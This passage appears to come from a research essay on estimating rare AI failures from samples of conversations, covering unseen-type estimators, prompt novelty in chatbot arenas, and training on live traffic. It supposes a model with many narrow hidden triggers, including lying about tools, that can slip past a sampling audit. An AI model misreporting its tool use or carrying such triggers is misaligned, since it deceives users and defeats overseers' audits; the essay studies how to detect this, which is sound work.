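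This works because each of the 20 conversations can be treated as a new draw and compared with the other 19. Seventeen share a type with at least one other conversation and three don't, so a conversation was new to the rest of the sample 15% of the time. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, note that the estimate is exactly right on average for a sample one draw smaller, so its bias is tiny when N is large.

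*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) adapts the method to cases where only some types are of interest, such as failures. Suppose a model has a million different narrow triggers, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Together they cause a failure in one conversation in 10,000. A sample of 700,000 conversations would contain about 70 failures, nearly all from different triggers. Dividing 70 by 700,000 gives an estimate of one in 10,000 for the probability of failure from triggers that the sample missed, which is correct because they account for almost all of the failure probability.

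This works only if the auditor can tell the triggers apart. If the auditor records all 70 cases as "lying about tools", the sample contains one type of failure, seen 70 times, and the estimate for unseen types falls to zero. The estimate is also zero if the model has a single trigger that never appeared in the sample. Lee and Böhme cite general error bounds that shrink only in proportion to 1/√N, which is about one in 840 for 700,000 conversations, so an estimate of zero can't rule out a rare trigger.

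Measurements of chat logs depend just as heavily on what counts as a type. Arena compared prompts from 355,575 contests between models in 2024, treating two prompts as duplicates if they scored at least 0.7 for similarity in meaning. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate from any earlier day. This share levelled off at 70% to 80% as the record grew, so more data did not exhaust the new prompts. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) used a stricter test based on matching text and found that only about 9% of prompts in a smaller set of contests were duplicates.

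Both figures come from people who were comparing chatbots, so ordinary use may be more repetitive. Average rates can also be predictable even when most prompts are new. For example, the next 100,000 conversations can contain about as much lying about tools as the last 100,000, even if most of them are new.

### Training on live conversations

Companies that train on live traffic could measure whether rare failures become rarer, but the published results are mostly averages. Cursor reports that real-time training of Composer 1.5 increased the share of its edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. It also says the training signal is noisy and needs large batches to show progress, so a few penalised failures in a batch would probably have little effect. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* likewise reports gains for users overall, from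 a fixed set of conversations.

*CARE* (2026) describes a more selective system that trains customer-service agents on confirmed failures. Before training on a failure, the system must establish that the model caused it, rather than a tool, a prompt or the judge. It must then find the first wrong decision and build a verified repair. This could make better use of each failure that does occur.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives a more direct reason for caution about averages. It studied medical agents that gathered information over several turns before answering. Reinforcement learning that scored only the final outcome could raise the agents' average performance while making them worse on rare, high-risk cases. If earlier training had left the agents poor at handling such cases, reinforcement learning did not reliably fix this.
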